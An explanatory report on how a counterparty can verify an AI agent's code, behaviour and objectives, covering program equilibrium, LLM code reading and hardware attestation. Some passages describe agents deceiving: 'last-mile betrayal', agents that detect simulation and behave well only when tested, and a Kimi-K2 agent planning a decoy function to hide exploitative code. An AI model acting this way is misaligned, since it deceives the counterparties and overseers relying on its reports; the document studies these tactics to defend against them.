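# Verifying an AI agent's code or objectives to a counterparty

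## What has to be verified when an agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts to complete a task instead of only answering questions. Companies already let such agents make deals. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits. People still negotiate for the suppliers, but the report treats agents on both sides as a near-term extension.

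An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. The counterparty, the other side in the dealing, wants to know what the agent will do but often has only the principal's word for it. Verification gives the counterparty evidence instead, which may be the agent's code, a report from the hardware that runs it, a cryptographic proof or test results.

### Two purchasing agents

Suppose a bicycle maker and a scooter maker both need the same motor controller, which is in short supply. Each company's agent must place one order by midnight without seeing the other's order, and the companies do not expect to compete for parts again. An agent can order what its company needs (cooperate) or order double and hoard the surplus (defect). The table gives each company's gain, with the bicycle maker's first.

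| | Scooter agent orders what it needs | Scooter agent hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle agent orders what it needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bicycle agent hoards** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If the scooter agent shows restraint, the bicycle agent gets 5 by hoarding (T, the temptation to defect) and 3 by not hoarding (R, the reward for joint cooperation). If the scooter agent hoards, the bicycle agent gets 1 by hoarding (P, the punishment for joint defection) and 0 by not hoarding (S, the payoff of a lone cooperator). The bicycle agent does better by hoarding in both cases, and the scooter agent has the same payoffs, so both hoard and each company gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both showed restraint. Talking beforehand does not help, since an agent that has promised restraint still gains by breaking the promise.

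Suppose the scooter maker sends an agent that orders the needed amount if the bicycle maker's agent follows the same rule, and hoards otherwise. The bicycle maker can see this rule and knows that the agent cannot do anything else. If the bicycle maker sends an agent that hoards, the scooter maker's agent recognises it and hoards too, so the bicycle maker gets 1. If it sends an agent that always cooperates, it gets 0. If it sends an agent with the same rule, it gets 3. The bicycle maker therefore chooses the agent with the same rule, and the scooter maker has no reason to change its own choice.

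*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, sets the same example in a divorce. Each spouse may hire a lawyer or appear in person. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs above, a flexible lawyer earns 3 against another flexible lawyer, 1 against a tough one, 5 against a spouse who cooperates in person and 1 against a spouse who fights in person. No other choice earns more in any of these cases. The result depends on the lawyers knowing one another's types, an assumption the paper states in brackets.

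Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, argues that a game in which players see each other's complete strategies is not well defined. Given any list of strategies that respond to one another, one can construct a new strategy that answers each entry differently from the way that entry answers itself, so the list is never complete. If players see only which broad class a strategy belongs to, cooperation is still possible, even when agents that cooperate with everybody share a class with agents that cooperate only within the class. The useful information is what the other side will do against a cooperator, which is much less than its complete strategy.

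### Delegates with visible instructions

The reasoning is older than AI. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, observed that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, provided the other side can see the instructions and their rigidity. For example, the agent could be a messenger with a final offer, if time will run out before the principal can reach him. Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments. Cryptographers use "commitment" in a different sense, so the strategic kind is better called a binding promise, meaning one that a party cannot break or would lose by breaking.

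Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) formalized this observation as a theorem in *Observable Contracts*. In their model, players hire agents to play for them, and everyone knows the contracts between players and agents. Every Pareto optimal outcome (one that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another) can then become the unique equilibrium of the game in which players choose contracts. Joint restraint in the motor-controller case is one such outcome.

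The theorem assumes that the other side sees the contract and believes it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a hidden contract cannot work as a binding promise if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He added that these conditions typically fail in practice, and that a clause written to motivate an agent or share risk may then also commit the agent credibly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of moving first, though van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this result depends on ruling out strategies that randomise.

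The assumption looks easier to meet for software, because one can copy a program and hand it over. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence of posts about conflict between very advanced AI systems, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) raise the possibility that such systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them until satisfied. A reader asked how anyone would tell a true copy from a fake. One of them replied that there was plenty of theory about programs that read each other, but no paper they knew of really discussed how an agent gets enough evidence that it holds the other's actual code. They had written the passage assuming that advanced systems might solve this problem, but conceded that those systems might equally find new ways to deceive.

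*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding promises also enables extortion and brinkmanship. A counterparty who can see that an agent cannot back down has as much reason to believe its threats as its promises.

### What a deployed agent consists of

"The other's actual code" is an imprecise phrase for a present-day agent. The deployed agent is everything that determines its actions. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that runs its loop of planning, acting and observing, and a scaffold that connects it to tools and memory. A finer division is more useful to a counterparty because the principal can alter each part separately.

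| Part | What it is | A change that would make the purchasing agent hoard |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers of the neural network, which fix how it turns inputs into outputs | Further training that rewards large orders |
| Surrounding code | The program that feeds the model and turns its output into actions | A line that doubles the quantity after the model has chosen it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions in ordinary text | One added sentence calling the rival a known hoarder |
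| Memory | Notes and records from earlier work | A false note that the rival broke its last deal |
| Tools | Outside services the agent can use | A second supplier account |
| Sampling settings | Rules for drawing each next word from the probabilities the model computes | A setting that makes unlikely answers more frequent |

Small details in these parts can decide a deal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its access system during the negotiation. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. Nobody tampered with the model, and a counterparty could not have discovered the problem even by examining every weight.

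An agent given the same prompt can take materially different actions on successive runs, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes, and a principal can make any number of cryptographically identical copies of it. A counterparty therefore cannot establish which agent it is dealing with by observing the agent's behavior.

### Four claims

When the scooter maker tells the bicycle maker "our agent will not hoard", it makes as many as four claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

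The **identity claim** is that the agent now acting is the one that was shown or tested. Suppose the scooter maker hands over its agent on Monday, the bicycle maker's engineers test it for three days, and on Thursday night the agent places the order with the same weights, code, prompt, memory, tools and settings. The identity claim is true, but the engineers still don't know how the agent will respond to messages they didn't test. They never tried a message from the supplier saying that stock would run out within the hour, and the agent orders double when it reads one.

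Commercial schemes use "identity" in another sense. The "know-your-agent" credentials in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) establish which agent is acting, for which principal and with what authority. The paper distinguishes these credentials from claims about reliability. Such a credential would show the bicycle maker that it is dealing with the scooter maker's agent, but not whether the agent is Monday's version, unless the credential is also tied to the tested files. *AgentDID* (2026) also points out that an adversary may replay a genuine credential, or cause an agent to give false information about its current state.

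The **behaviour claim** is that the agent will act in a stated way in stated situations, for instance that it will order at most 400 controllers whenever the other agent follows the same rule. This is the claim needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and by Wärneryd's argument a narrow version of it is enough. Even if the claim holds and the agent orders 400 with or without a rush message, its aim may still be to put the bicycle maker out of business. An agent with that aim would sign an exclusive contract for the whole of next year if the supplier unexpectedly offered one, and it would break no stated term by signing, because none covers that situation.

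The claim that failed there is the **objective claim**, which is about what the agent is trying to achieve, including in situations nobody tested. It is the most valuable claim to a counterparty because no list of situations is complete, but a good record is weak evidence for it. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. Sometimes the parties can do without the objective claim. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that holds an agent to a formal contract by checking each action before it happens. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The system refuses because the hotel has no qualifying rating, so it never has to detect the motive. The system enforces only what the contract specifies,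 so if two hotels both qualify, the agent can still pick the one that pays commission.

The **persistence claim** is that the agent will stay as it was when verified and that its principal will not replace or bypass it. Suppose the scooter maker's agent is exactly what it appears to be, including its settled aim of sharing scarce parts fairly. The scooter maker could still swap it for another agent, or leave it unchanged and have an employee phone the supplier with a second order. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection among the difficulties for schemes in which agents bind themselves by showing their code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that an agent may set up a trick before it opens itself to inspection, by changing something elsewhere in the world.

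This problem also arises in economic models of delegation. According to *Commitments with Third Parties*, hiring an agent under a visible and irrevocable contract helps the principal only if the principal can cut off further communication with the agent or between the agent and the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they renegotiate, and the principal does no better than it would have done alone. Schelling's messenger meets this condition because nobody can reach him before the deadline, but a software agent on its principal's own server does not meet it by default.

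For a single order at midnight, the bicycle maker needs a behaviour claim about one situation, an identity claim that covers every part in the table, and persistence for a few hours, including some assurance about the telephone. It can do without the objective claim. A supply partnership over several years would bring situations that nobody had listed, so the bicycle maker would then rely heavily on the objective claim.

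### Hashes, commitments, provers and verifiers

Several verification methods rely on a few ideas from cryptography. A **hash** is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma in a system prompt gives a different one. With a good formula, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. The scooter maker can therefore publish the hash of its agent's files, and anyone who later receives the files can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Because two files with the same meaning have different hashes if they differ by even a space, *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) requires one standard encoding for the requests it handles.

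A **cryptographic commitment** is a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it. It is written Com(*m*; *r*), where *m* is the content and *r* is a random number. To open the commitment, the principal reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce the published value. A commitment should be binding, so that the principal cannot open it to different content, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the content before it is opened. A hash of the content alone is binding but may not be hiding. If the secret is the agent's largest permitted order, a whole number between 1 and 10,000, the counterparty can hash all 10,000 candidates to find the match. Including the random number prevents this. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* uses a hash without the random number in its proof of concept and describes the lack of secrecy as a limitation.

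Both devices concern files. A matching hash shows that the file received on Friday is the one committed to on Monday, but not that the machine that placed Thursday's order was running it.

The **prover** makes a claim and produces the evidence for it, and the **verifier** checks that evidence. In the motor-controller deal, each company is a prover for its own agent and a verifier for the other's. Checking evidence can take much less work than producing it, just as checking a solved puzzle takes less effort than solving it. Ciliberto and colleagues use this difference by requiring their agent to find a formal proof, before each action, that the action keeps the contract. Finding the proof may take a long search, but this work falls to the untrusted side. A small program called the Airlock then checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct. A third party may run the Airlock,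 so the family in the travel example never has to examine the agency's agent. Both sides still have to establish that the Airlock being run is the program they agreed on, which is again an identity claim, but about a much smaller program.

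## Showing the source code

Suppose the scooter maker sends the bicycle maker the full text of its purchasing agent before the midnight deadline. The argument that this makes restraint safe has three premises:

1. The program that places the order is the one in the text.
2. The bicycle maker can work out from the text what the program will do.
3. Nothing outside the text changes what the program does.
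4. Therefore the bicycle maker can make its own restraint depend on the scooter maker's, and the scooter maker gains nothing by hoarding.

A company can always send one program and run another, so the counterparty needs other evidence that the code it was sent is the code being run, such as a signed report from the hardware. The source code sometimes reveals outside influences. For example, a reader can see a line that fetches instructions from a server at 11 p.m., though not what the instructions will be. Other influences don't appear in the source code at all. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) can add a back door that appears in no source file. The scooter maker's staff can also still phone the supplier, and the source code wouldn't show that either.

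Most of the theory takes the text as genuine and complete, and asks how much one party can learn by reading it.

### Three ways to read a program

In the standard model, each party submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses that party's action. A pair of programs (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a **program equilibrium** if neither party gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays fixed. For the first party, this means *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) ≥ *U*₁(*q*, *p*₂) for every program *q*, where *U*₁ is its payoff from the resulting actions. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

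In his own example, as Oesterheld (2018) restates it in *Robust program equilibrium*, the program cooperates if its opponent is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. This is the conditional rule from the motor-controller case, except that it requires the same text rather than just the same rule, and it supports joint restraint for the same reason. The program doesn't need to interpret the other text, because a copy of itself will do whatever it does.

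The scheme's weakness is that it treats harmless differences the same as harmful ones. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld says that it would break if one program had an extra space, or said "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". The parties therefore have to agree on the text beforehand. Two companies with different suppliers and account numbers would have to move those details into separate files, which the comparison wouldn't cover.

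An exact match also doesn't guarantee a fair deal. Both companies could submit a program under which the scooter agent cooperates 60% of the time and the bicycle agent always cooperates, but either agent hoards if the other company submits anything else. With the payoffs used here, the bicycle maker would get 1.8 on average and the scooter maker 3.8. The bicycle maker would still have no reason to submit a different program, because it would then get at most 1. Any outcome can be an equilibrium in this way if each party gets at least what it would get when the other punishes it.

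A more tolerant program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of requiring the opponent to be a copy. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one such program, usually known as DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). It searches every possible proof of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one shows that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit this program, provided that its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

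Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect.

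The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let *p* be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and write □ₖ*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *k* characters". If such a proof exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p* true. So □ₖ*p* implies *p*, and the proof system can prove this implication from DupocBot's code. Löb's theorem states that a system which can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" can also prove *p*. The bounded version extends this to proofs of limited length, provided the limit is high enough. So there is a proof of *p* short enough to find, and both copies find it and cooperate.

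The proof avoids the endless chain with a self-referential sentence, Ψ: "If this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate." If the agents can verify Ψ, they can also verify that they will cooperate, and verifying that makes them cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so this reasoning proves Ψ. The agents can find this proof, so they cooperate.

DupocBot tolerates extra spaces and rearranged lines, but it defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too tangled to yield a short proof of cooperation. Searching through all strings in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The default action matters too. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect, yet by the same theorem two copies of it defect against each other.

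*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Other pairings remain undecided. If an opponent cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed, DupocBot has to prove that failure, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit.

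Oesterheld's alternative replaces proof with simulation. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, so his program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. With ε = 0.05, two such programs run an average of (1 − ε)/ε = 19 nested simulations before one of them cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that action, so both parties cooperate.

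Against this program, an opponent that always hoards gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. One that hoards with probability 0.1 gets about 2.9. Both get less than the 3 they would get from full cooperation.

Simulating an opponent shows what it does in one run, which is useful only if it behaves the same way in the real interaction. In the model it always does, because the opponent receives the same input in both cases. A real agent that could check the time or contact a server might detect the simulation and behave well only during it.

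The method can fail when there are more than two parties. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the number of simulations grows instead of falling to zero. The program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, though it could safely defect and get 5 instead of 3.

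The two companies don't have to choose the same method. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a variant of DupocBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". That is easy to prove about the simulating program, which copies its opponent's move. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does the simulating program.

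### Rice's theorem and programs that are easy to check

No algorithm can decide for every program, from its source code, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

No checker can always tell whether a purchasing agent will hoard. To prove this, suppose one could. For any program *M*, we can build an agent that runs *M* to the end and then orders double. This agent hoards if *M* finishes and never orders anything if *M* runs forever. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

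A purchasing agent with a midnight deadline always stops, so in principle the bicycle maker could test it on every input, but in practice there are too many. Messages of exactly 100 letters alone number more than 10¹⁴¹. DupocBot searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate, and treats the opponent as a defector if it finds none. It therefore rejects some honest programs but never accepts a dishonest one.

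The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the bicycle maker needs to check only one program, and a scooter maker that wants to be believed can choose one that is easy to check. For example, the program might pass every order through a final line that reduces any quantity above 400 to 400. A reader who confirms that the program runs this line once and can't place orders in any other way knows that it will order at most 400, however complicated the rest of the code is.

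The scooter maker can also send a proof along with the program. George Necula introduced this idea in 1997 as **proof-carrying code**. The reader publishes a rule, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the reader runs a small checker on the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock divides the work the same way for single actions. Critch and colleagues note that if DupocBot's search starts with the right proof, two copies finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This removes the exponential search, but somebody still has to find the proof.

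Finding proofs has become much easier. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a programming language in which a small kernel verifies every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which took about two months to develop. Readers do not have to trust those agents, because the kernel rejects any faulty step. But the programs in question are only a few lines long, and a proof covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that an agent orders at most 400 controllers from one supplier does not rule out orders from another supplier.

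### How well language models read code

Without a proof, the bicycle maker might ask a language model to read the scooter maker's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well this works on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The programs averaged 76 lines, and 85 of them used randomness. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. By Wärneryd's argument, a counterparty most needs to know how a program treats a cooperator.

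To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers prepared two harder versions. In the "masked" version they removed comments and replaced strategy names. In the "obfuscated" version they also replaced function, variable and parameter names with meaningless strings. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, was right for 88.0% of the masked programs and 84.2% of the obfuscated ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.2% and 83.4%. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

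Much stronger models are now available, including the Claude models that wrote the Lean proofs, so a counterparty could probably score well above these results. However, training data may have helped the models, because the library is public and the strategies are well known. The average score is also a poor guide when the other side picks the program, because a company that wanted to mislead its counterparty would look for, or write, a program that the model misreads. At 88%, o4-mini misread about 29 of the 239 programs.

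Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also examined deliberate deception. They had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead the opponent through their code where that helped. Each match lasted ten rounds, and an agent could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

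The deceptive agents took somewhat more from the cooperative agents but did not substantially outscore their opponents overall. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to look one move ahead and exploit its opponent's predictable play. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program has neither, and anyone who reads it can see the look-ahead. The instructions for the coding step had forbidden comments, so the set-up blocked part of the plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that deception through code is hard, especially for a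 more capable model with time to test its disguise on a copy of the reader.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, cooperated in 85.5% of moves. But the prompt also suggested tit-for-tat (start by cooperating, then copy the opponent's last move) as a fallback, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate without reading each other's code. Programs that accept looser matches are also easier to fool. Filan described a programming tournament in which many entrants cooperated with any program that contained a string suggesting cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier contest contained such words but defected.

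### When the reader sees only part of the program

Companies will often disclose less than their agent's full source code. They might allow some test queries, or reveal only which model the agent uses. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted.

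They then prove a limit on what such partial knowledge can achieve. Suppose each party could replace any program it submits with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the party likes. If parties do not randomise over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without any disclosure. In the motor-controller case, both companies hoard. Testing from outside has the same problem whenever an agent can tell the test inputs from the real ones, because it can behave well in the tests and as it likes elsewhere.

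Their experiment had more hopeful results. It used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least α to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity, so a higher α makes it more cautious. The researchers varied the transparency level *t*, which is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They used two kinds of signal, one based on how differently two programs behave and the other on how much their code differs.

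At α = 0.8 with behavioural signals, cooperation appeared abruptly. Every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 was mutual defection, but at *t* = 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population in which the more successful programs spread reached it. At α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals based on code. At α = 1, where programs require certainty, both kinds of signal had to identify the opponent completely. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at full transparency, but no simulated population settled on it there.

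These thresholds depend partly on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

The theorem and the experiment differ because the experiment included no lookalikes. A party had to choose one of eight known programs, and none of them was, for instance, a copy of DupocBot with one letter changed so that it defects even after finding its proof. A company writing its own program could submit exactly that, and a signal based on code similarity would barely change. Partial disclosure is therefore much better evidence when the other side must choose from a short list of known agents, such as unmodified products from a few suppliers, than when it can build its own.

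### When the agent is a neural network

When an agent is built on a language model, the program around the model may be short and clear, but the decision to hoard comes from the model's billions of weights, which nobody can read like a list of instructions. If the scooter maker hands over the weights along with the code, prompt, memory and settings, the bicycle maker can run the agent on any message it likes, but it can't work out by reading them what the agent will do with messages it hasn't tried.

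Exact match still works on weights, since a hash can show that two files are identical. But two companies using the same model will usually give it different prompts and memories, which a match on the weights does not cover. Proof search mostly fails, because researchers have no general way to prove how a large network will behave across realistic messages. Handing over the weights mainly makes simulation possible, though the agent may recognise that it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and large networks, and expect tools for examining a network's internal workings to help. Audits with such tools provide a different kind of evidence from reading code.

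Disclosure is also risky. The weights may be the developer's most valuable property, and a counterparty that has them can search for messages that make the agent concede. The prompt and memory may contain the highest price the company would pay. A program can be designed to reveal such private information only on agreed conditions, but handing over the files reveals all of it at once.

Another option is to have the model write a short program that acts in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi-K2 describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a single Python function, which chose every move. The counterparty then has to read only a page of code and can ignore the model's weights. Whatever aims the model had when it wrote the function, they can affect the interaction only through that code.

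For the motor-controller order, the two companies could agree on one short program of about twenty lines that takes the quantity each company needs as input and sets a fixed cap on orders. Tennenholtz's exact match would then be practical, because agreeing on twenty lines is far easier than agreeing on an entire AI agent. The companies could also attach a proof that the program respects the cap. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not attempt formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models can be verified this way.

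The approach suits dealings that a short rule can cover. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from round to round because variants of tit-for-tat were nearly as good as anything else. In the Coin Game, where players also had to move around a grid, the programs grew more complicated for most of the match. A negotiation over delivery dates, quality and price would probably need judgement that nobody can write down in advance. The program could call the model for that judgement, but the counterparty would then again be relying on weights it cannot read. It could still rely on any fixed limit in the code, such as the cap of 400, that applies whatever the model outputs. The scooter maker would also have to show that the supplier accepts orders only from this program, not from the model that wrote it.

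## Hardware attestation of the running agent

The scooter maker can send the bicycle maker the source code for one program and then run another. **Attestation** is meant to rule this out. A chip in the machine running the agent signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded, using a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The bicycle maker then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer, but no longer has to take the scooter maker's word for which program is running.

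The agent usually runs inside a **trusted execution environment**, or enclave, an isolated part of a chip designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that early enclaves such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer kinds, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so they can run ordinary software.

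### How the protocol works

Suppose the two companies have agreed on a purchasing program, and each has computed the program's **reference value**, the hash that a machine running exactly this program should report. At 11 p.m. the bicycle maker checks the scooter maker's agent as follows.

1. While the scooter maker's machine starts, the chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads, from the firmware up to the agent. It combines them into a running value, *m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ᵢ)), where *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece, H is the hash formula and ‖ joins two strings. The final value, *m*, is the **measurement**, and it changes if any piece changes.
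2. The agent creates a pair of keys inside the enclave. It signs messages with the private key, which never leaves the enclave, and anyone can check those signatures with the public key, *pk*.
3. The bicycle maker sends a **nonce**, *n*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key together: σ = Sign(*m* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*pk*)). The signed values and σ make up the attestation report.
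5. The bicycle maker checks that σ comes from a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip, that *m* equals the reference value, and that *n* is the number it has just sent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the same three checks in a design for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant proposals. If any of them were left out, the scooter maker could cheat. It could write the report itself if nobody checked the signature, run a hoarding program on a genuine chip if nobody compared the measurement, or resend last week's report if there were no nonce.

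The report describes the machine at 11 p.m., and the order goes out at midnight. In between, the scooter maker could keep the honest agent running to answer challenges while a different program negotiates. The key pair from step 2 prevents this. The agent signs every later message with its private key, which no other program has, and the bicycle maker ignores any message without a valid signature. If the scooter maker shuts the enclave down, the key is lost, and a replacement agent needs a new key and a new report. The scheme works only if the measured program never signs text written by someone outside the enclave. The bicycle maker can check this in the source code.

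A system can also attach a fresh report to every message. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built one that does this in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. Each report includes a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. In tests, the researchers changed a line of the measured code 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and the check caught every change.

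The scooter maker needs the same evidence about the bicycle maker's agent, so the protocol runs in both directions. This makes Tennenholtz's exact-match program usable between machines. Each agent reads its own measurement from its chip, compares it with the measurement in the other agent's report, and cooperates if they match. Neither program has to contain the other's hash. Two identical programs couldn't do this, because writing a hash into a file changes the file's hash.

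The companies don't need to use the same brand of chip. *AI Identity* describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD chips establish trust in each other. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) cites another scheme in which agents of different organisations verify each other's enclaves without leaking business data to each other or to a central checker.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published an architecture for attestation in January 2023 and a format for the signed claims in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies both to AI agents. The architecture separates the verifier, which checks the report, from the relying party, which acts on the result (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). The bicycle maker could do both jobs or have an outside service check the report.

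### What the measurement has to cover

An attestation report supports the identity claim only for the parts of the deployed agent that the chip has measured, and each part poses a different difficulty.

| Part | How a report can cover it | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The enclave hashes the file as it loads | A large model runs on many accelerators, and each needs its own attestation |
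| Surrounding code | The chip includes it in the measurement at launch | The counterparty must be able to rebuild the same file from source code it has read |
| System prompt | The enclave hashes the text, which can stay secret | A hash does not reveal what a secret prompt tells the agent to do |
| Memory | The enclave hashes the starting contents and logs each change | Memory changes during work, so the launch measurement goes out of date |
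| Tools | The measured code fixes which outside services the agent may call | The chip does not measure the services themselves |
| Sampling settings | The enclave hashes the settings file | The same settings can still produce different answers |

The tools row matters most when the model is an outside service. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an Amazon enclave and checks that the enclave holds the exact software they chose. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so the model that makes the decisions runs outside the enclave. If the scooter maker's agent worked this way, even a perfect report would cover only the code around the model, not its weights.

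Commercial services have left similar gaps. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (August 2026), an independent check, traced the chain of attestation reports behind an encrypted AI service from the company Venice. The measurements did not cover the model's weights or the software that serves the model. The gateway, which passes on users' requests, assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed file that the chip had measured. Someone could also have added an administrator's login key to the enclave without the report showing it. The check still found that the attestation gave users substantially more evidence than they would have had without it.

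A public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, tests such services every day. In a snapshot from May 2026, one of 22 entries from four providers passed every automatic check required for its type, though several of the others failed because the service was offline or no longer offered the model. On 5 May a client program found that a service run by NEAR AI had silently switched from DeepSeek-V3.1 to Qwen3.5-122B. Attestation exposed the switch only because the client compared the name of the model that was answering with the name of the model it had requested.

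Even a complete measurement is useful only if someone can connect it to a program they have read. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. Neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their private AI clouds when *private ai clouds are the future of inference* compared them, and Google had not published its source code. Reproducibility is much easier to achieve for the twenty-line purchasing program than for a whole operating system, but the measurement covers both.

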